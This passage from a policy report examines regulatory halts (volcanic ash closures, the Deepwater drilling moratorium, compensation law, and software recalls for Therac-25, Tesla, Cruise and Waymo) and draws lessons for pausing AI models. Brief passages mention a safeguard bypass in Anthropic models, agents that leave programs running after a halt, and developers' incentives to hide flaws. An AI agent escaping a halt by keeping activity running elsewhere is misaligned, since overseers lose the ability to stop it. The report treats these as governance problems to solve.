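The authorities therefore wrote the exit criterion during the halt. They could have done so at any time in the 28 years since the British Airways incident, but manufacturers had little reason to find out how much ash an engine could take while planes could fly around it. The British government had not prepared either. The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reports that the government had dropped volcanic eruptions from its assessment of major risks in 2009. A parliamentary committee later criticized the government for often seeking scientific advice only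 after an emergency had begun, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011).

The new limit was closer to an expert judgment than to a measured boundary between safe and unsafe air. According to Rolls-Royce's *Volcanic Ash and Aviation* (2017), people in 2010 assumed that ash became visible at about 2 milligrams per cubic meter, and scientists reexamined that assumption the following year. In July 2011, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wrote in *Flight operations in the presence of volcanic contamination* that there was still no clear threshold for dangerous ash.

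Regulators allowed for this uncertainty by reopening airspace in stages. Airlines had to inspect planes that flew through lower concentrations of ash, and at first all flights had to stay 60 nautical miles away from the denser areas. The CAA removed this buffer on May 10, after almost three weeks without reports of damage to engines or airframes.

### Was the closure justified?

Gislason and colleagues compared ash that fell in Iceland on April 15 with ash from April 27, when water was no longer reaching the crater. The early ash was much finer, with particles smaller than 10 micrometers making up at least 20 percent of its weight, compared with less than 2 percent for the later ash. Fine particles travel farther and melt more easily. The early particles were also harder than airplane windows and stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. The glass in the ash finished melting at about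 1,150°C, well below the 1,500°C or more that jet engines reach.

A news release about the study, *Ash analysis validates volcano no-fly* (2011), concluded that the authorities "certainly made the right decision." The study does show that the ash could damage an airplane. But the amount of damage would have depended on how much ash a plane met over London or Frankfurt, which samples collected on the ground in Iceland cannot show.

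Some direct evidence of danger came from two Finnish F-18 fighters that flew on the first day, April 15, and returned with melted ash in their engines. But a writer in SOUE News (2011), an Oxford engineering society's newsletter, argued that the flight ban reduced the risk to life by a negligible amount compared with the inconvenience, since ash had never killed or injured anyone on an airplane. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because ash had already shut down all the engines on two airliners.

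According to Gislason and colleagues, the volcano's ash production fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after April 18, and the fine ash had stopped by about April 20. Airlines therefore resumed flying as the danger was decreasing, and their safe flights after April 20 are little evidence that flying would have been safe on April 15 or 16. Stopping flights at first was reasonable, since nobody knew what level of ash was safe and the early ash was unusually hazardous. The zero limit probably kept some airspace closed longer than necessary, though nobody can say how much.

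### Moving the decision to the airlines

Regulators later allowed some flights in ash denser than the original limit if the airline had a **safety case**, a document explaining how it would manage the risk, with advice from the aircraft and engine makers. The table compares the first two sets of rules with the current system, as described in the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*.

| Forecast ash per cubic meter of air | Until April 20, 2010 | From April 20, 2010 | Current UK rules |
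|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 milligrams | No flying | Normal flying | Below the lowest ash category |
| 0.2 to 2 milligrams | No flying | Flying with extra inspections | Flying after the airline assesses the risk |
| 2 to 4 milligrams | No flying | No flying | Only with a safety case accepted by the CAA |
| 4 milligrams or more | No flying | No flying | Only with an accepted safety case; some airlines must also confirm that no dense ash is present |

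Another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, tested the new approach in May 2011. Airlines canceled only 900 of the 90,000 flights scheduled in Europe over three days. The new rules probably helped, but cancellations were also low because the eruption was shorter than the one in 2010 and different in character.

Manufacturers now have to do more in advance too. In *CRD to NPA 2011-17* (2012), the European regulator EASA rejected requests to make its proposed ash rules voluntary for them. A manufacturer could do less testing by declaring that its product tolerated no ash, but this might put off customers. EASA also warned that airlines could avoid disruption only if they already had the necessary approvals when an eruption began. This gives companies a commercial reason to prepare that they largely lacked before 2010. However, it has not made engines much tougher, and the CAA did not expect a significant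 further increase in ash tolerance in the short to medium term.

Published limits work for volcanic ash because an eruption does not change in response to them. If the FAA had announced how many hijackings would close US airspace, attackers could have planned around the number. Stopping a deliberate attack therefore depends more on the judgment of someone like Sliney, who needs the authority to act and accurate information.

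It is also harder to tell when a deliberate threat has passed than a natural one. US officials reopened airports on September 13 after tightening security, without knowing whether more hijackers were waiting. Once European regulators had an ash limit, they could check each new forecast against it. When dense ash returned in early May 2010, they closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland and left most of Britain open.

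## Court challenges to halts and compensation for their costs

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured out of BP's well for almost three months. The US government stopped most new deepwater drilling, and companies that had no part in the accident sued. A judge blocked the halt within a month, but drilling did not resume, and six years later courts were still deciding who should pay for the lost business.

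### The judge who blocked the drilling moratorium

On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells, which his department defined as those in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits, but wells already producing oil could continue. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies vessels to drilling rigs, sued on June 7, and other companies soon joined the suit.

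A US court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious." Judges may not substitute their own view of the danger, but the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the action it chose. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), Judge Martin Feldman found that the department had probably failed to do this and issued a preliminary injunction on June 22. The department had not analyzed the danger at the other 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. It had not explained how long the new safety measures would take, or considered suspending each rig only until it complied with them. It also had not given a reason for the 500-foot limit, although its own safety report discussed the added risks of drilling below 1,000 feet.

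The department had also damaged its credibility. Its report said that seven experts from a National Academy of Engineering list had reviewed its recommendations. But officials had added a general moratorium after the experts' final review, and five of the experts had never agreed to it.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes an environmental lawyer who used the same comparison to defend the halt, arguing that the government could reasonably ground a fleet of 747s after one crashed. Aviation regulators do ground a whole model when they cannot tell which airplanes are safe, but those airplanes share a design. The rigs belonged to many companies, though all relied on blowout preventers, the heavy valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The government had worrying test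 results for this equipment, including a study in which the blades that should cut through the drill pipe failed on three of six rigs. Feldman could not see how that justified a limit based on water depth.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that the ruling ignored the emergency. The criticism is fair, because oil was still escaping and nobody fully knew why the well had failed. But Judge Feldman was asking mostly for explanations, and the Interior Department had taken more than five weeks to prepare its order.

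### A second order to the same effect

Salazar said on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order, and did so on July 12. According to the government's own account in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the new order filled several of the gaps Feldman had identified.

| Question | May order | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Why stop other companies' rigs? | Deepwater drilling posed an "unacceptable threat" | Nobody had a proven way to contain another deepwater blowout, and the BP spill was using all the response equipment |
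| Which wells? | Those in more than 500 feet of water | Those using blowout preventers on the seabed or on floating rigs |
| For how long? | Six months | Until November 30, or earlier if officials resolved the safety, containment and response problems |

The second reason for stopping other rigs was that any new spill would do more damage than usual if every skimmer and containment ship was busy. This reason was particularly strong because it applied even to a perfectly run rig.

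In practice, the new order stopped the same drilling as the old one. Feldman found the department in contempt of court and later ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. A federal appeals court reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Southwick (2013) explained that the injunction had covered only the May order and its failure to give reasons, and did not forbid a new order, even an identical one. The dissenting judge warned that the ruling would encourage officials to find creative ways around court rulings.

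Hornbeck had also argued that the law did not allow a six-month halt on all deepwater drilling, however well the department explained it. Feldman never decided that question. If he had ruled for Hornbeck on it, the department could not have reinstated the moratorium just by explaining it better.

Drilling did not restart during the 20 days between the ruling and the second order. Six days after the ruling, an official told industry representatives at a meeting that a second moratorium was coming, and one representative took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. A company needs to know that it can keep operating before it brings back an expensive rig, so an authority that loses in court can often keep work halted by saying it will issue another order.

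### What the moratorium cost

Salazar lifted the halt on October 12, seven weeks early. On September 30, his department had issued new safety rules that companies had to meet to get a drilling permit. Some called the rules a "de facto moratorium," according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Permit approvals returned to their earlier level only toward the end of 2011, so for some companies the halt effectively lasted about a year and a half.

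An oil industry group had predicted more than 30,000 job losses, and the government estimated in September that 8,000 to 12,000 jobs would be lost temporarily. In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Aldy (2014) tested such predictions by comparing employment in coastal counties with employment farther inland, before and after the spill. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling, employment rose by 1.2 percent relative to the inland counties and wages rose by about 2 percent.

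The moratorium may still have done harm. The clean-up employed nearly 50,000 people across the Gulf, and Aldy's method cannot fully separate the jobs it created from those the moratorium destroyed. Aldy had also worked in the Obama White House in 2010. But other evidence suggests that layoffs were limited. Only five of the 46 rigs operating in the Gulf at the time of the explosion had left by September 10, and rig owners kept most of their crews. Aldy suggests that the owners had reason to wait because the moratorium might end early.

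The owners therefore carried much of the cost, and those with large debts were least able to bear it. ATP Oil & Gas had borrowed heavily to spend over $1 billion on infrastructure for wells it then could not drill. It sued the government in June 2012 (UPI, 2012) and filed for bankruptcy that August. Seahawk Drilling had gone bankrupt in February 2011. It blamed the government for withholding permits, although its rigs worked in shallow water, where the moratorium did not apply. Perez cites a much more pessimistic study, which estimated that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent. The jobs figure is hard to reconcile with Aldy's data, but the fall in permits fits the slow return to normal in 2011.

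### When a US government owes money for a halt

The law Hornbeck sued under lets a court cancel an agency's order but not award damages. A company that wants money usually has to argue that the government took its property or broke a contract.

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Officials who seize land for a road must pay for it, but they usually owe nothing for restricting how an owner uses property unless the restriction is extremely severe. Since the *Penn Central* case of 1978, courts have mostly decided whether a restriction requires payment by weighing the economic loss, the investments the owner reasonably made expecting to continue that use, and the character of the government's action. Courts normally require payment without this weighing when a rule permanently destroys all the economic value of a piece of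 land.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban on building does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up a plan to protect the water, and landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property for that time. The Court reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends, and that officials who had to pay for every moratorium might rush their planning or skip the moratorium. Owners can still win compensation under the *Penn Central* factors, and the Court said that moratoria of more than a year deserve special skepticism.

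Contracts can give a halted company more protection. In the 1980s, the government sold offshore oil leases and then prevented the companies from drilling. Courts found that it had broken its contracts and awarded the companies about $1 billion, according to Justia's *NYCAL Offshore Dev. Corp. v. United States* (2014). But ELR's *Century Exploration New Orleans LLC v. United States* (2014) reports that two companies lost a contract claim over requirements introduced after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Their lease allowed the government to change its safety rules. The terms of a lease or license can therefore settle in advance who bears the cost of a halt.

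### Germany's payments to its utilities

German courts considered the three-month reactor moratorium of 2011 separately from the permanent phase-out that followed. In 2013, a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order closing RWE's Biblis plant was unlawful because officials had not given the company a hearing beforehand and had not shown the kind of danger the law required. As in *Hornbeck*, the government had acted on a general fear raised by an accident elsewhere, without explaining what was wrong with the plants it closed.

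Winning damages was harder. In 2016, courts in Bonn and Hanover rejected claims by two other utilities, EnBW and E.ON, for about €261 million and €380 million, because the companies had obeyed the order without challenging it. A prompt lawsuit would have suspended the order. Under this rule, a company that cooperates in an emergency and sues later may lose its right to compensation. The utilities dropped most of their remaining lawsuits over the moratorium as part of a deal on the cost of nuclear waste.

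Germany's nuclear phase-out cost the government more. In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law and ruled that it was not an expropriation, since the state had not acquired the plants. But the court required compensation for electricity that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall had the right to generate under the 2002 phase-out law but could no longer produce in time. It also required compensation for investments that companies made between late 2010, when the government extended the reactors' lives, and March 2011, when it reversed itself. In 2020, the court found parliament's first attempt at compensation inadequate.

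The German government settled with nuclear operators over its nuclear phase-out in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. Vattenfall also ended an international arbitration case in which it had claimed several billion euros. Most of the money compensated the companies for rights that the state had granted and then made worthless. A government can limit the cost of a future halt by not promising companies that they can operate for many years.

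### Four ways to pay

Courts decide the minimum that a government owes. Legislators and companies have often chosen to pay more.

| Who pays | Example | What the payment covered |
|---|---|---|
| The public | US airlines, 2001 | Losses from the grounding and from the fall in travel until the end of the year |
| The company at fault | Boeing, from 2019 | Airlines' losses while they could not use the 737 MAX |
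| The halted company | European airlines, 2010 | Their own losses, plus meals and hotels for stranded passengers |
| The public, at rates fixed in advance | Owners of culled livestock | The value of the animals, but usually not income lost while barns stand empty |

Congress acted fastest for the airlines. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a law offering up to $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees. The government paid out about $4.6 billion of the grants but guaranteed less than $2 billion in loans. Compensating airlines for the few days when the government had closed the airspace was easy to justify. But the grants also covered losses in the following months, when passengers were afraid to fly, so they became a general rescue of a struggling industry.

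By January 2020, Boeing had set aside about $8.3 billion for its MAX customers, some of which it would provide as discounts and services over several years. It also paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million after the 2024 door plug accident. These payments were relatively simple to arrange because Boeing knew its customers, had contracts with them and wanted to sell them more airplanes.

BP had no such relationship with most of the companies that the drilling moratorium idled. Under US law it had to pay for economic losses resulting from the spill, and six companies argued that this included losses from the moratorium. Judge Carl Barbier rejected their claims in *In Re: Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2016). He found no sign that Congress had meant a polluter to pay for losses caused by later government action against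 a whole industry. The Coast Guard, which runs a federal fund for victims of oil spills, had also been refusing such claims, according to Claims Journal's *BP Avoids Lawsuits Over Oil Drilling Ban That Followed Gulf Spill* (2016).

BP set up a $100 million charitable fund for rig workers under an agreement with the White House. Claims Journal (2010) reported that up to 9,000 people were expected to apply but only 356 had done so nine days before the deadline, because employers had kept so many workers on. The fund paid $5.6 million to 347 rig workers, then opened a second round for people in supporting jobs and paid $5.8 million to 408 of them. The fund did not cover employers, who had borne most of the cost.

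When regulators closed European airspace after a volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010, EU law still required airlines to look after stranded passengers. Ryanair refused to pay the expenses of Denise McDonagh, who was stuck in Portugal for a week, and argued that the eruption was too extraordinary for the rule to apply. In 2013, the EU's highest court ruled that the law had no such exception and set no limit on the length or cost of care, although passengers could claim only reasonable expenses. The court noted that airlines could pass the cost on through fares. The rule protects passengers well, but it gives airlines a strong reason to oppose a closure from its first day.

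### Does paying farmers make them report disease?

Governments have paid farmers for culled animals for more than a century, though the law does not always require it. In 1928, the US Supreme Court let Virginia destroy infected cedar trees to protect apple orchards without paying for the trees' value. Officials pay for livestock largely because they depend on farmers to report disease. But farmers who expect payment may spend less on preventing infection.

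Brian Gramig and colleagues (2009) built a mathematical model of how compensating farmers for livestock disease affects prevention and reporting. Farmers know how careful they were before an outbreak and whether their animals are now sick, but the government does not. A generous payment encourages farmers to report disease, but it also reduces their losses from infection and so weakens their incentive to prevent it. A single payment therefore cannot easily encourage both.

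The same conflict would arise with an AI developer. Suppose a developer finds a possible flaw, and reporting it would lead to a pause costing the developer $20 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw will be discovered and bring a $100 million penalty. That is an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer has a financial reason to stay silent. If the government covered $12 million of the cost of a pause, reporting would cost the developer only $8 million, and it would do better to report. But a flaw would now cost it $8 million instead of $10 million, so it would also have slightly less reason to prevent one. Raising the penalty for concealment to $300 million would encourage both reporting and prevention, as long as the chance of getting caught was still 10 percent. At 1 percent, the expected penalty would be only $3 million and the developer would again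 stay silent, so compensation is most useful where concealment is hard to detect.

There is some evidence that farmers respond to payments in this way. Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm (2000) studied the long US campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. They found more confirmed cases when the government's payment was high relative to the market price of sheep. The higher numbers could mean that owners looked harder for sick sheep, which was the purpose of the program, or that they took less care to keep their flocks healthy.

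The US campaign against tuberculosis in cattle, which began in 1917, paid owners for only part of their losses. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode consider it a great success. The infection rate fell from about 5 percent of cattle at the start to below half a percent throughout the country by the early 1940s. But testing was often compulsory, and in 1931 Iowa's governor sent in the National Guard after farmers blocked it. Partial payment didn't prevent good results, but officials also needed the power to enforce the program.

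Recent policy has tried to encourage farmers to report disease without rewarding carelessness. US payments for bird flu cover birds that officials destroy, not those that have already died, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money as the disease spreads through the flock. Dutch rules have similarly paid full value for healthy animals, half for sick ones and nothing for dead ones. But these payments did not solve the problem of preventing outbreaks. By late 2024, the US government had spent more than $1 billion on bird flu payments, and dozens of commercial farms had suffered more than one outbreak. It then began requiring many large poultry farms to pass a biosecurity audit before being paid for another infection. Wild birds can infect even a well-run farm twice, so repeat outbreaks do not prove carelessness, but an audit can help show whether a farm took proper precautions.

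### Should AI developers be paid for a halt?

The case for compensation is strongest when an authority halts a developer that followed the rules, based on evidence that later proves wrong. Because the halt is meant to protect the public, it is reasonable for the public to share the cost. Developers also know the most about their own models, and like farmers, they may be more willing to report a problem if reporting it would not ruin them. A small company with large debts could fail during a halt that a richer rival would survive, as ATP's bankruptcy suggests.

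The main argument against paying developers is that they choose to build the models and keep the profits, so they should bear the cost of making them safe. Payment could encourage them to release models earlier and test them less. It could also discourage officials from ordering a halt that might cost billions of dollars, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Tahoe-Sierra*. Deciding whether a halt was mistaken would also be difficult, since a pause can be right even if engineers later find no flaw.

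Current US law mostly favors not compensating companies for a halt. A court would probably not treat a short order to stop using a model as a taking that requires compensation, because the developer would keep the model and could use it again. An order to hand over or destroy the weights would be more likely to count as a taking. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and weights that a company has kept secret would probably qualify. Perez finds that existing AI rules do not specify who would be liable for a wrongful interruption.

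As a compromise modeled on the livestock programs, the government could pay part of the cost of a halt when a developer promptly reports a problem in its own model, and nothing when the developer has hidden evidence or failed a safety audit. The same law could separately protect customers, as European law protected air passengers, but cap what a developer would owe.

Whatever the rule on compensation, officials would have to give reasons for a halt that could survive a court challenge. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models in June 2026, it cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, according to Perez. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so such an order might survive. A safety regulator without that deference should expect questions like those Feldman asked in 2010,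 including why it had stopped other companies' models when only one model was known to have failed.

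## Recalling software in cars and medical devices

A recall of faulty software can cost its maker far less than the 2010 drilling moratorium cost rig owners, because the product often stays in use while engineers fix the software. When Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023, owners could keep driving them. Stopping use is a separate decision, and a hard one when the suspected cause is a software error that nobody can see or reliably reproduce.

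### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). At least three died from their injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or aim a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, a patient could receive about 100 times the intended dose. Earlier machines from its manufacturer, AECL, had hardware interlocks, which physically blocked the beam when the turntable was in the wrong position. The Therac-25 relied mainly on software to do this.

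After the first overdose, in Georgia, AECL said the machine could not have caused it. After the second, in Ontario, its engineers could not reproduce the fault but guessed that a small switch had failed. They changed that part of the design and claimed to have made the machine 100,000 times safer. In March 1986, a hospital in Tyler, Texas, stopped using its machine after another overdose. AECL found nothing wrong and the hospital resumed treatment, but four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

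The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out how to reproduce the error. It occurred only if the operator corrected a mistyped entry within about eight seconds, so someone testing the machine slowly would never have seen it. As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the key used for such corrections and tape over the switch beneath it.

The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while the agency and the manufacturer, AECL, discussed corrections. In January 1987, an unrelated software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. On February 10, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, 20 months after the first overdose. Canada's regulator did the same. An FDA official wrote that month that even if the latest fix worked, "I am not convinced that there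 are not other software glitches."

AECL had repeatedly treated its failure to reproduce a fault as evidence that the machine was safe. An FDA official reasoned that a program with two unrelated dangerous errors probably contained more. This was a better basis for deciding whether to halt use of the machine, but the FDA reached it only after the sixth overdose.

The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable before treatment could resume, a condition that could be met without finding every error. AECL added a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The FAA later accepted the Boeing 787's enclosed battery on similar grounds.

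The corrections were still hard to check. AECL would not show hospitals its source code, and one set of its test results seemed to prove a fix had failed. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) records that all eleven machines stayed in service after AECL refitted them, with no more reported accidents.

### Recalled devices that stay in use

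Software has become a common reason for recalling medical devices. The FDA reviewed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 percent, to software. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the error while changing the software after the device went on sale. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013) studied 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and traced about 23 percent to computer failures, roughly two-thirds of them in software. The studies used different categories, so they give only a rough idea of the increase.

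Hospitals sometimes keep using a recalled device because stopping would be worse for patients. In its 1987 request, the FDA let hospitals use the Therac-25 if an individual patient's need outweighed the risk. Baxter's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, had years of faults, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the company to recall and destroy as many as 200,000 of them. Hospitals could not replace that many pumps quickly, so the FDA gave Baxter until July 2012 to finish.

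Installing a fix can also be dangerous. In August 2017, the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because hackers could have reprogrammed them, though nobody was known to have been harmed. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, and the manufacturer's experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003 percent chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would fail if every patient had the update. The FDA advised against removing the pacemakers and told patients to discuss with their doctors whether to have the update.

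### Tesla's recall of two million cars

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and provide a free remedy. Owners traditionally took their cars to a workshop, but if the remedy is new code, the manufacturer can often send it **over the air**, through the car's internet connection. "Recall" then refers only to the legal process, since nobody has to bring the car back or stop driving it.

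Tesla's recall concerned Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse," such as failing to watch the road. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, some built as early as 2012.

NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla agreed to the recall 28 months later, "while not concurring" with the agency's analysis. In the meantime, Tesla could presumably have switched Autosteer off remotely and left the cars usable, but NHTSA did not require this. The agency eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part.

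Tesla's update made some warnings larger, checked more strictly that drivers were paying attention, and suspended Autosteer for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Its letter to Tesla the next month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners of existing cars also had to turn on one of the new safeguards themselves and could turn it off, even while driving.

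The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because a feature used in two million cars will be involved in some crashes even if it becomes safer. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles drivers covered with Autosteer before and after the update, which would allow a fairer comparison based on crashes per mile. Fixes for simpler faults are easier to check. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after the company corrected the problem remotely, as Quartz (2026) reported.

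Over-the-air updates reach a much larger share of recalled cars than workshop repairs do. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7 percent of the recalled Teslas had the Autosteer update by the end of March 2024, and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025. Another Tesla software recall, for a fault in detecting an unlatched hood, had reached 99.3 percent by mid-2026. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office found that manufacturers typically repaired only about two-thirds of the vehicles in recalls generally. The gap may be partly because many vehicles in those recalls were older and had changed owners. Completion rates for software recalls measure only whether a car has the new code, so the Autosteer figures include cars whose owners never turned on the optional safeguard.

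### Why California suspended Cruise

A federal recall corrects a product, while a state permit determines whether a company may operate a service with it. In September 2021, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits that let two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge the public for autonomous services (California DMV, 2021). The DMV can suspend such a permit even if the manufacturer has already corrected the software. It suspended another company's permit, Pony.ai's, after one of the company's cars hit barriers in the road. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, NHTSA considered Pony.ai's correction sufficient for the three affected cars, but the DMV required a safety driver when it reinstated the permit.

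On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. DMV officials said that the video Cruise showed them the next day ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging.

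On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. That November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. Correcting the software did not restore officials' trust, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators, and the next month its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. As with the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, it became harder to settle whether the company was fit to operate the technology than whether the technology was safe.

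### Waymo's repeated fixes

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it does not have to wait for customers to install an update. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater. That same day, the company restricted where and when its whole fleet could operate, more than two weeks before it filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But several of Waymo's problems continued after it tried to fix them.

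| Problem | Waymo's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | Updated every car by November 17, 2025 | NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater, April 2026 | Restricted operation the same day | Waymo was still developing a final fix when it filed the recall |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Restricted freeway driving from May 19, then updated every car by June 29 | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 |
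| Entering closed freeway lanes, fall 2026 | Updated the software on November 6 | Three cars entered closed lanes on November 9 |

Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA was examining in 2026 happened after Waymo's fix, according to CBT News. But almost a year had passed since the fix, so this is weaker evidence that it failed than it sounds. There was an earlier warning in late 2025, when the Austin school district reported five incidents that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district also asked the company to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

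A day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. In response to the freeway incidents, the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from November 11, though it did not announce the ban until November 17. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the ban did not cover, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

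Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. The other was for the closed lanes, and the temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

California has also created a procedure for halting robotaxis in an emergency. Emergency officials can electronically mark an area as off limits, and the operator must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that violates the restriction can lose its permit.

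### Could stopping robotaxis cost lives?

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, taking them off the road could cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, and a halt shifts 20 million miles of travel from Waymo's cars to human drivers. The human drivers would have four serious crashes, compared with 0.2 for Waymo's cars, so the halt would cause about four extra crashes.

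This is a good argument against stopping the whole service over a minor fault, but it is weaker against California's order. Waymo's cars could still use city streets, so the state kept most of whatever safety benefit they offer. An overall crash rate is also a poor measure of the risk in a rare situation, such as a closed freeway lane with people working in it. None of that fall's 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision or injury, but 11 is too few to show that the next would be harmless. Waymo's cars share software, so the same mistake can affect many of them at once. On May 18, seven of them entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

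The figure comes from Waymo, which has a stake in it. The benefit also depends on how people would otherwise travel, since a passenger who takes a train instead avoids most of the risk of a human driver.

### Updating an AI model, and losing track of it

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers has much the same control as Waymo. It can restrict, replace or withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. It doesn't need to find its customers or persuade them to install anything. Tesla had less control because each car had to receive and install the Autosteer update, and almost 24,000 cars still lacked it after two years.

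But a fast update can fail to fix a fault or introduce a new one. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes three days after an update meant to reduce the problem, and most of the device software errors that the FDA counted in the 1990s came from later changes to the software. Restoring an earlier version, as airlines did with the Airbus A320 in 2025, can be safer, but only if that version lacks the same fault. A regulator would have reason to keep a restriction on an AI model until tests showed that the update worked, as California has done with Waymo.

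A developer also has central control only over the systems it runs. Perez warns that stopping an AI system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, for example when an agent has started other programs. A developer cannot update published weights that other people have already downloaded. AECL knew which hospitals had its eleven machines and could write to all of them, but a developer may not know who has copies of its weights.

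## How halts ended, and what made them fast and accepted

California's order against Waymo ends when the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Other halts have ended on a fixed date or after a vote, and some have never ended. The table compares the main halts, counting time from the earliest event that pointed to the danger, such as the first of the two 737 MAX crashes.

| Halt | Warning to halt | Length | Exit criterion | Who certified it |
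|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | 2 days | 4½ months | None written; in practice, the exchange rate | The Exchange's Committee of Five |
| US banks, 1933 | 20 days | 1 week for the first banks | A license for each bank | Treasury |
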